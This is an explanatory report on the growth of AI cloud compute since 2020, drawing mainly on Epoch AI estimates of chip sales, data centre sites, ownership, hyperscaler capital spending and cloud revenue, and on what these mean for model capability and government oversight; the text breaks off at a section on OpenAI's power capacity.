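# The growth of AI cloud compute since 2020 and its link to model capability and governance

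## What AI cloud compute is and how it is counted

AI cloud compute is computing capacity from specialised AI chips in data centres, which companies use themselves or rent to customers over the internet. Developers need it for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of the public figures on this capacity come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it from company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports. The figures are easy to mix up because they may refer to the chips a company owns, the chips it rents, or the computation that went into a single model.

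### Chips, clusters and clouds

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives as leading examples Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (GPUs, which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

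One chip is far too small and slow to train a large model, so developers network many chips into a cluster that works on one job. The cluster's combined memory limits how large a model it can train. In 2020, Microsoft described two ways to divide the work. Engineers can cut the model into layers and place the layers on different machines, or give several copies of the model different batches of training data and average the copies from time to time. Either way, the machines exchange numbers constantly, which makes the network as important as the chips. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with switches, storage, ordinary processors, cooling and power supply. Together, the chips and this other equipment draw roughly twice as much electricity as the chips alone.

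A cloud provider rents out machines in its data centres. The largest data centre operators, or hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Not every hyperscaler is a cloud provider, since Meta has had no cloud division and has built mainly for itself. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so there can be more than one company between a chip and the person using it.

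Customers use the chips for two kinds of work. In training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In inference, the model produces answers while its parameters stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, kept the two separate. The researchers trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested the model on new tasks by putting instructions and a few dozen worked examples into its input, without changing its parameters. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so much of a company's compute is not used for training. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went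 to research and development, which includes experiments as well as the training of released models.

### Operations, speed and the H100 yardstick

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a unit of speed. People often confuse the two, but they are as different as kilometres and kilometres per hour. FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

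Training a model like GPT-3 takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about five years to do this training, and 10,000 would need about four and a half hours. Real training would take longer, because it reaches only part of the peak speed and often uses a slower number format.

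An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored with eight binary digits. Halving the digits roughly doubles the speed, so two chips' speeds are comparable only at the same precision and under the same assumptions about the calculation. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, exactly twice the figure above. The higher figure applies when half the values in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

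Epoch AI uses the lower figure to put all AI chips on one scale, the H100-equivalent or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Nvidia's newer GB200 reaches about 5,000 trillion operations per second, 2.53 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so 100,000 GB200s count as 253,000 H100e. Some newer chips count for less than one H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, or 0.66 H100e, and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, comes to only about 0.15. Counting chips without converting them would treat a GB200 and an H20 as equal, though the GB200's peak speed is about 17 times the H20's.

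The scale is limited because it measures only peak arithmetic speed. Inference also depends on how fast a chip can read its memory and pass data to neighbouring chips. According to a November 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e understates how much newer hardware has added to that capacity. It remains the most widely available common unit, but it is better for comparing hardware than for comparing how well that hardware performs in practice.

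### Owner, user and training run

A data centre's owner and its user are often different companies. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle site in Indiana and Anthropic as its user, and Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google and Meta mostly own their chips, but their AI laboratories have to share them with the rest of the company, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta uses much of its compute to select posts and advertisements, and Google uses about half of its compute for its cloud business.

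The estimates below, for the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | Main owners of the chips | Compute the developer used, in H100e (90% interval) | Compute the parent company owned, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | no parent company |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 4.98 million |
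| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | no parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 2.31 million |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google DeepMind may have had less to work with than OpenAI. The intervals are too wide to rank the developers. Those for Google DeepMind and Meta rest partly on guesses about how each parent company divides its chips, and Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share anywhere between a third and two thirds. It is also unclear what should count as a developer's use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including that work could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter. The last two columns cannot be added together, because the chips that Google rents to Anthropic count both as compute Google owns and as compute Anthropic uses.

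Neither column shows how much compute was used to train any particular model. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. By the end of that year it had between 500,000 and 800,000 H100e, so the run used the equivalent of 2 or 3 per cent of that total. A company can double its chips without doubling its largest training run, or make the run several times larger by moving chips from other work. A run's size is measured in total FLOP, which depends on how many weeks the cluster ran as well as how many chips it had.

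### Stocks, flows and doubling times

A stock is everything installed at a given date, and a flow is what companies add over a period. The stock can keep growing while the flow falls, as happened with Nvidia's H100 and its close relative, the H200. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 of these chips in the first quarter of 2023, 151,000 in the second, 260,000 in the third and 422,000 in the fourth. With the 39,000 sold in 2022, the stock at the end of 2023 was about 928,000. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold 681,000, 14 per cent fewer than in the quarter before, but the stock still grew by 23 per cent, to 3.6 million.

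The amount of compute sold also exceeds the amount running, because cloud companies take weeks or months to install the chips they buy. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

Analysts often give growth as a doubling time. To turn a doubling time of m months into a yearly multiple, count how many doublings fit into a year:

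yearly growth = 2^(12/m)

A doubling time of nine months means growth of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5 times a year. A doubling time of seven months means 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year. The difference compounds, so after three years the starting amount has grown 16-fold at the first rate and about 35-fold at the second.

Both rates appear in Epoch AI's work, and both describe growth in the compute sold each quarter. The faster one covers the years from 2022. Epoch AI has applied it to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like all the compute in existence, but Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales. The slower one, which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, covers quarterly sales since 2024. Much of the difference comes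 from the choice of years, since the longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the capacity companies installed that year was 2.7 times what they had installed in 2024. The stock can grow faster than annual installations when a boom starts from a small base, because each year's additions are large compared with everything installed before. If installations kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the stock's growth would approach the same rate.

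### The starting point in 2020

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer in its Azure cloud, built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores, and Microsoft said it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed computers in the world. In the same month OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips, in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, according to *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview by the neocloud Lambda. Microsoft's announcement does not mention GPT-3, so it is unclear whether this was the same machine. If the 10,000 GPUs were V100s, which peak at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and have no faster 8-bit mode for this work, the supercomputer equals about 630 H100e. Meta's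 cluster for Llama 3, four years later, was about 25 times as powerful.

### Three claims to test

People who write about AI compute often treat three claims as one: that compute has grown fast, that this growth has made models more capable, and that governments' ability to oversee AI has fallen behind. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be false even if the others are true.

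Measuring how fast AI cloud compute has grown is mostly a matter of counting, though researchers risk counting chips sold as chips in operation, or attributing an owner's chips to a developer. The link to capability is harder to establish. In Microsoft's 2020 announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asserted the link by calling larger systems an important component in training more powerful models. But developers also improved their methods and data over the same years, so the fact that compute and capability rose together does not show how much of the improvement came from compute. To estimate that, researchers have to vary compute while holding the other factors constant, separate the influences statistically, or look for cases in which compute and capability did not rise together.

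Governance capacity here means the legal authority, staff, money, information and technical tools that public bodies have to oversee AI. These can change independently. For example, a parliament may require developers to report their largest training runs without funding staff to read the reports.

Governance capacity has no unit like the H100e, and comparing its growth rate with that of chips would be a mistake. A regulator does not need three times the staff because a data centre has three times the chips. Concentration may even make the work easier, since hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute and inspectors have few companies to visit. A better test is whether officials can complete specific tasks in time, such as finding out who is running a very large job on rented chips or checking a developer's account of how it trained a model. Both tasks are harder when the company that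 owns the chips is not the one using them. Several governments impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. A developer can calculate how much compute it used from its own records. The cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily whether the customer used them for one large training run, many small experiments or inference.

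## Hardware counts from chip sales and data centre surveys

Nobody publishes a total for the world's AI compute, so researchers estimate how fast it has grown. Some start from chip companies' revenue, while others identify data centres one by one. Both methods give estimates of between two and three and a half times a year, and this agreement is more convincing because the methods are prone to different errors.

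### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips from the revenue. The researchers split each quarter's revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia executives told investors. They then divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips, and convert that number to H100e.

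A rough version for 2024 needs only one line of arithmetic. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from this business. Epoch AI puts the share of the H100 and H200 at roughly 80 per cent and their average price at about $28,200:

$102.3 billion × 0.8 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's full model works quarter by quarter and gives 2.7 million for the calendar year. The figure is lower partly because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips brought in about a third of the revenue in the last quarter.

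Prices are the least certain input. In 2023 and 2024, journalists and analysts reported H100 prices from $20,000 to $40,000, and some of those figures included part of the server around the chip. Halving the assumed price would double the estimated count. Epoch AI therefore repeats the calculation many times with prices drawn from a plausible range. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds of the middle estimate to about 1.5 times it.

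One check on Epoch AI's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his Blackwell figure equals 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells.

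The match with Nvidia's count for the H100 and H200 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that, after fixing a coding error in January 2026, its researchers found that their count exceeded Nvidia's and raised their price assumptions, which returned the total almost to where it had been. The Blackwell count is a fairer test, and it was 15 per cent too low.

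Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products, and does not disclose how many it gets. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Custom chips made up 65 to 70 per cent of that, and Meta bought some of them, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. TPUs had no market price, so the researchers estimate one by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and power parts. At a gross margin of 60 per cent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

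They also have to guess which generations of TPU Google bought in each quarter. In January 2026, after talking to experts, they assumed that Google had switched to newer generations sooner than they had previously thought. This change raised their estimate of the number of TPUs by 5 per cent and of the TPUs' total compute by 36 per cent.

For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI settled on about 800,000. The disagreement hardly affects the world total, because even 800,000 Ascend chips equal only about 530,000 H100e.

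Errors in these estimates distort the growth rate only if the percentage error changes over time, for example because the assumed prices drift away from what customers pay or because the researchers add new chip designers partway through. If every year's count were 1.5 times the true number, the growth rate would still be correct.

### The count year by year

Epoch AI's sales data begins in 2022, but its separate estimate for Nvidia alone goes back to 2019. It puts growth in Nvidia's installed compute at about 2.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every ten months. At that pace, installed compute would have grown a little over fivefold between the start of 2020 and the start of 2022. The yearly rate is an average fitted over several years, so it cannot show whether growth in 2020 differed from growth in 2021.

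It also leaves out Google, which was already using TPUs. TPUs supplied about a fifth of the compute in Epoch AI's data for the first quarter of 2023, the earliest full quarter with TPU estimates. If their share was similar in 2020, the Nvidia figures miss a fair amount of compute but still give roughly the right growth rate.

The totals below for 2022 to 2024 are sums of the quarterly figures Epoch AI released in January 2026. That release lacked most of the last quarter of 2025, so the final row is Epoch AI's later total of about 20 million H100e minus the totals for the earlier years.

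| Year | Compute sold in the year, in H100e | Compute sold since the start of 2022, in H100e | Chip designers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 0.28 million | Nvidia, and Google in the last quarter |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | Nvidia and Google |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
| 2025 | about 13 million | about 20 million | as in 2024 |

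These totals change as new evidence comes in. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative compute at more than 15 million H100e. The later figure is higher partly because it includes the rest of 2025 and counts more powerful TPUs.

Chip sales boomed after ChatGPT's release, rising from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. This is close to the sixfold rise that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for that year. Since 2024, growth has been about 2.5-fold a year. There are signs that it slowed further within that period, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by July 2026.

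Epoch AI's 3.3-fold rate for the whole period since 2022 (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1) is probably a little high, because its data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Sales in 2024 were 4.1 times those of 2023 when all five designers are counted, but 3.1 times for Nvidia and Google alone.

Epoch AI does not correct for the change and expects it to matter little because the other designers made under 10 per cent of chips in early 2024. But in its own January figures, those designers supplied about 25 per cent of the compute sold in that period, although Epoch AI later cut its estimate for Amazon. The rate of 2.5 since 2024 avoids this problem and is a better guide to the recent pace.

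Much of the growth now comes from faster chips. Nvidia sold about 1.21 million AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 15 per cent. But the total compute of the chips sold nearly doubled, from 1.24 million to 2.37 million H100 equivalents, because Blackwells had replaced most of the H100s and H200s.

Google's purchases show the same pattern. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the compute of the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. A year earlier, about 780,000 TPUs came to only 0.8 million H100e. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same quarters, but a shift of a month or two would not explain a gap of that size.

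Performance per dollar across all AI chips also rose 49 per cent a year from 2023, after inflation. But there was almost no improvement until the middle of 2024, when it began to climb, roughly doubling as Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

In the table, the stock of compute grew 4.4-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025. That slowdown would have happened even if companies had kept increasing their purchases at a steady rate. Suppose the stock grew by a factor r last year. Then a share of 1 − 1/r of today's stock is new. If additions grow by a factor g, next year's additions equal g times that share, and so:

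next year's stock growth = 1 + g × (1 − 1/r)

With r at 4.4 and g at 2.5, the formula gives 2.9, which matches what happened in 2025. Putting 2.9 back in gives 2.6, and putting 2.6 back in gives 2.5. The value then stays at 2.5, because the result equals r only when r equals g. The stock's growth rate can therefore fall as the effect of the first surge fades, even if additions keep growing at the same rate. A real change of pace would show up in the growth of additions.

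### Who owns the compute

Ownership has become more concentrated while the total has grown. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, when they held about 14 million H100e.

Google owned 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and nearly 4 million of that was in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures are less certain than the sales figures because Epoch AI first estimates how many chips exist and then divides them among buyers, using analysts' estimates, company disclosures, capital spending and studies of large data centres. The data leaves out chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

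Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The lower figure for China counts what Chinese companies own and the higher one counts where chips ended up, so the two are not directly comparable. They still leave China's share uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

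Smuggling does not close much of the gap with the United States. The ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Trade data mentioned by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggests that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, which would be about another 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. These amounts are large compared with the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies owned, but the five American hyperscalers had about 14 times as much as those companies.

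### Counting data centres one at a time

Data centre surveys count hardware system by system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers used automated web searches, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI system of its day.

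In a trend fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, performance rose 2.5-fold a year (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips in these systems and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which multiplies out to about 2.5.

The record itself rose more slowly. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 200,000 H100s and H200s and more than 50 times Summit's performance, an increase of about 1.9-fold a year.

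The difference arises because Summit and a few other early machines were far above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues cannot tell whether these were the largest systems until 2021 or whether their search missed bigger ones. The early machines also served mainly science, and few people used them for large training runs. The 2.5-fold rate therefore describes how fast the leading group of systems grew, and does not measure the growth of the single largest machine since 2019.

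In the survey, companies held about 40 per cent of the listed computing performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines, a difference that compounds to a factor of eight over six years. Governments that once ran some of the largest AI systems now depend on companies for most of their information about such systems.

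Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, which limits how far these shares can be trusted. They found about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. TPUs are particularly scarce in the list because Google says little about where it puts them.

The researchers believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but the ownership split may not be, because public laboratories usually announce new supercomputers and companies often prefer not to. If that pattern holds here, the private share was higher than 80 per cent. The list also gives China 15 per cent of total performance, well above Epoch AI's later figures, but it uses a much smaller sample and an earlier date.

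Epoch AI has since extended this kind of work with satellite images and building permits, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Images show when buildings and cooling equipment appear, and a permit may list how much power a site can use. That power limit roughly indicates how many chips the site can run. A B200, a Blackwell chip, draws up to 1,200 watts, and the rest of the data centre needs about as much again for each chip. A site with 100 megawatts could therefore run about 42,000 B200s, or 105,000 H100e.

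The same site filled with H100s would provide only about 71,000 H100e, so researchers also need to know which chips it contains. Epoch AI's 80 per cent intervals for its site estimates generally extend by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Such estimates can be wrong, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two sites Amazon built for Anthropic held about a million of these chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, it had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2s were at those sites. It published a total of about 2.5 million in January 2026, but a month later Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million.

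The estimate for the two sites could still be right, since a million chips is well within that total. The mistake was to infer unseen chips from visible ones. Correcting it removed about 0.7 million H100e from the count, or about 4 per cent of the world's compute.

### The largest site

Satellite images work best on very large sites, which are hard to hide. The table below lists the largest AI data centre at each date, according to Epoch AI. The last row comes from its November 2026 update.

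| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
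| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.5 million |

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this record was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2 has kept the record slightly ahead of that pace. Epoch's trend is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in the survey by Pilz and colleagues, but it covers little more than two years and only a handful of record holders, so one delayed building could shift it noticeably. Companies have announced even larger sites for 2027 and 2028.

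In September 2024 and again at the end of 2025, the largest site at the time held only about 2 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022. All the sites on Epoch AI's list together had between 3.5 million and 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little under a fifth of the total. Most of the world's AI chips are therefore in places that this survey has not identified, and researchers know of them only through sales.

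### What the counts leave out

Neither method shows whether anyone is using the chips. A satellite image can confirm that a building has gone up, but not how busy the machines inside it are. Suppliers also worry about the lag between delivery and installation. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship significantly more chips but sometimes wondered whether customers would deploy them, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

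Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken down or gone out of service, but this matters much less. All the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 came to about 1.6 million H100e, so if companies had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would fall by only 8 per cent.

The sales data also omits some makers, including Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI believes the chips it does not track add up to less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. It says that its research on most of these companies has been fairly shallow, and that it is confident partly because a maker as large as AMD would be hard to overlook.

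Data centre surveys miss secret sites, but chip sales figures still include the chips inside them if the chipmaker reports its revenue. This works well for Nvidia chips but poorly for Huawei's, because estimates of Huawei's output vary so much. Sales figures count smuggled chips correctly in the world total but assign them to the wrong country.

The largest gap is between peak speed and useful work. It shows in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which has grown far faster than its 8-bit compute. A test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis helps show how this can happen. It replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system, adding more until the responses become too slow, then divides the number of agents by the power the system draws.

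NVIDIA reports that a rack-sized system of its B300 chips, the later version of Blackwell, ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H100 generation. A B300 is rated at 2.53 H100e and draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, so its peak speed per watt is only about 1.3 times as high. The 20-fold figure is the manufacturer's best case, but even a much smaller gain would far exceed the 1.3-fold gain implied by H100e.

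H100e is a better guide to training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate there.

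## Company accounts and power disclosures

Estimates of chip sales start from what the sellers earn. The buyers also publish accounts, and some AI developers have disclosed how much electricity their computing uses or how much they spend on it. These records provide a second way to estimate how fast supply has grown, and they show how much of it reaches the companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

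### Capital spending from 2020 to 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The totals below come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the asset manager Vanguard. The last row combines reported spending with analysts' forecasts for the rest of the year.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capex | Change from the year before |
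|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

Other totals from company accounts are close to these but not identical. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a blog's annual review of the accounts, puts the combined total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The 2025 total equals Vanguard's, but the 2024 total is $10 billion higher, so the two series must count somewhat different things and the match in 2025 is partly luck. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* adds Oracle and puts the 2025 total at nearly $500 billion. Epoch AI's data from company filings begin in 2022, so they cannot confirm the totals for 2020 and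 2021.

Much of the disagreement comes from finance leases, which let a company use equipment for most of its working life and pay in instalments, much like buying it on credit. Microsoft made $29 billion of its $118 billion investment in 2025 this way, so counting only cash payments would miss about a quarter of the total.

The companies also use different definitions of capex when reporting to investors. Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, Meta includes repayments on its leases, and Alphabet, Google's parent, counts only cash payments. To get a consistent measure, Epoch AI replaced these totals with the sum of cash payments and new finance leases in each company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

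This measure still omits some data centres that the companies pay for in other ways. Meta's $27 billion Louisiana site, for example, belongs to a separate entity in which Meta holds 20 per cent. According to Platformonomics, Meta will book its payments for the site as running costs rather than capex.

Companies' financial years also end in different months, which makes their totals harder to compare. Oracle's ends in May and Microsoft's in June, so Microsoft reported July to September 2026 as the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. When spending grows by 70 per cent a year, moving a twelve-month window six months later raises the total by about 30 per cent.

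Some capital expenditure (capex) by the five hyperscalers is unrelated to AI. Amazon's capex also covers warehouses, robots and satellites, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion total in 2025. Google does not divide its capex among search, YouTube, cloud and AI. None of the five publishes the share that goes to AI.

Total capex can be a poor guide to AI compute. In 2023 AWS and Meta cut their capex and the hyperscalers' total fell slightly, yet Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled. Microsoft raised its capex by 45 per cent, and buyers outside the group also bought chips, but some of the money for AI chips probably came from budgets previously used for other equipment.

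Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the five companies' quarterly spending from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of 2025. It found growth of 72 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 66 to 78. Starting from a low point in 2023 raises this rate. Vanguard's totals grew by only 34 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025.

At 72 per cent, the five companies would spend about $770 billion in 2026, and their plans are close to that. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*) and Alphabet about $200 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The figures are roughly $175 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). These total about $740 billion,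 excluding Oracle. The equivalent figures from early in the year, compiled by Platformonomics, totalled about $645 billion.

The companies may not spend all their planned capex in time. Alphabet's capex more than doubled in a year to a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it must reach $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet the plan. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion.

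### Cloud revenue and the shortage of capacity

Sales at the three big cloud businesses accelerated in the third quarter of 2026. The AWS figures below come from Amazon (2026). The figures for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, come from Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Microsoft had never published Azure's quarterly revenue before.

| Cloud business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth in a year |
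|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

Combined revenue was about $110 billion, up 56 per cent from roughly $71 billion a year earlier. This is well below the growth in AI compute, as one would expect, since the revenue also includes storage, databases and ordinary computing, and each dollar spent renting AI chips tends to buy more computation as the hardware improves.

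Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. One chip every 14 seconds is about 2.25 million a year. AWS also had $578 billion in signed contracts for services it had yet to deliver, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the call. This backlog equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Microsoft has also struggled to bring capacity online fast enough to serve both its partners and its own models.

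Rental prices are better evidence of demand than executives' statements, because customers pay those prices, while executives asking shareholders to fund record spending have an incentive to describe demand as insatiable. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, as one would expect for an ageing chip. The trend reversed in 2026, and by May the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Customers were paying more for hardware that was no longer new, which is hard to explain without a shortage.

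Other reports from 2026 also describe a shortage of compute. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record capital spending. In June, Bogaart and colleagues described estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for tokens grew much faster than the capacity to produce them. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reported that Intel, which makes ordinary processors, told investors in the autumn that shortages of memory, packaging and other components had limited its shipments.

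A few customers account for much of the future demand for cloud compute. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend at least $389.9 billion on compute from suppliers including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI. It must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion of that by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud providers' backlogs therefore depend partly on whether Anthropic, a young company, can keep raising or earning enough to pay.

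### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over several years. Measured in electrical power, the capacity it reported was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure would supply about 1.5 million American homes.

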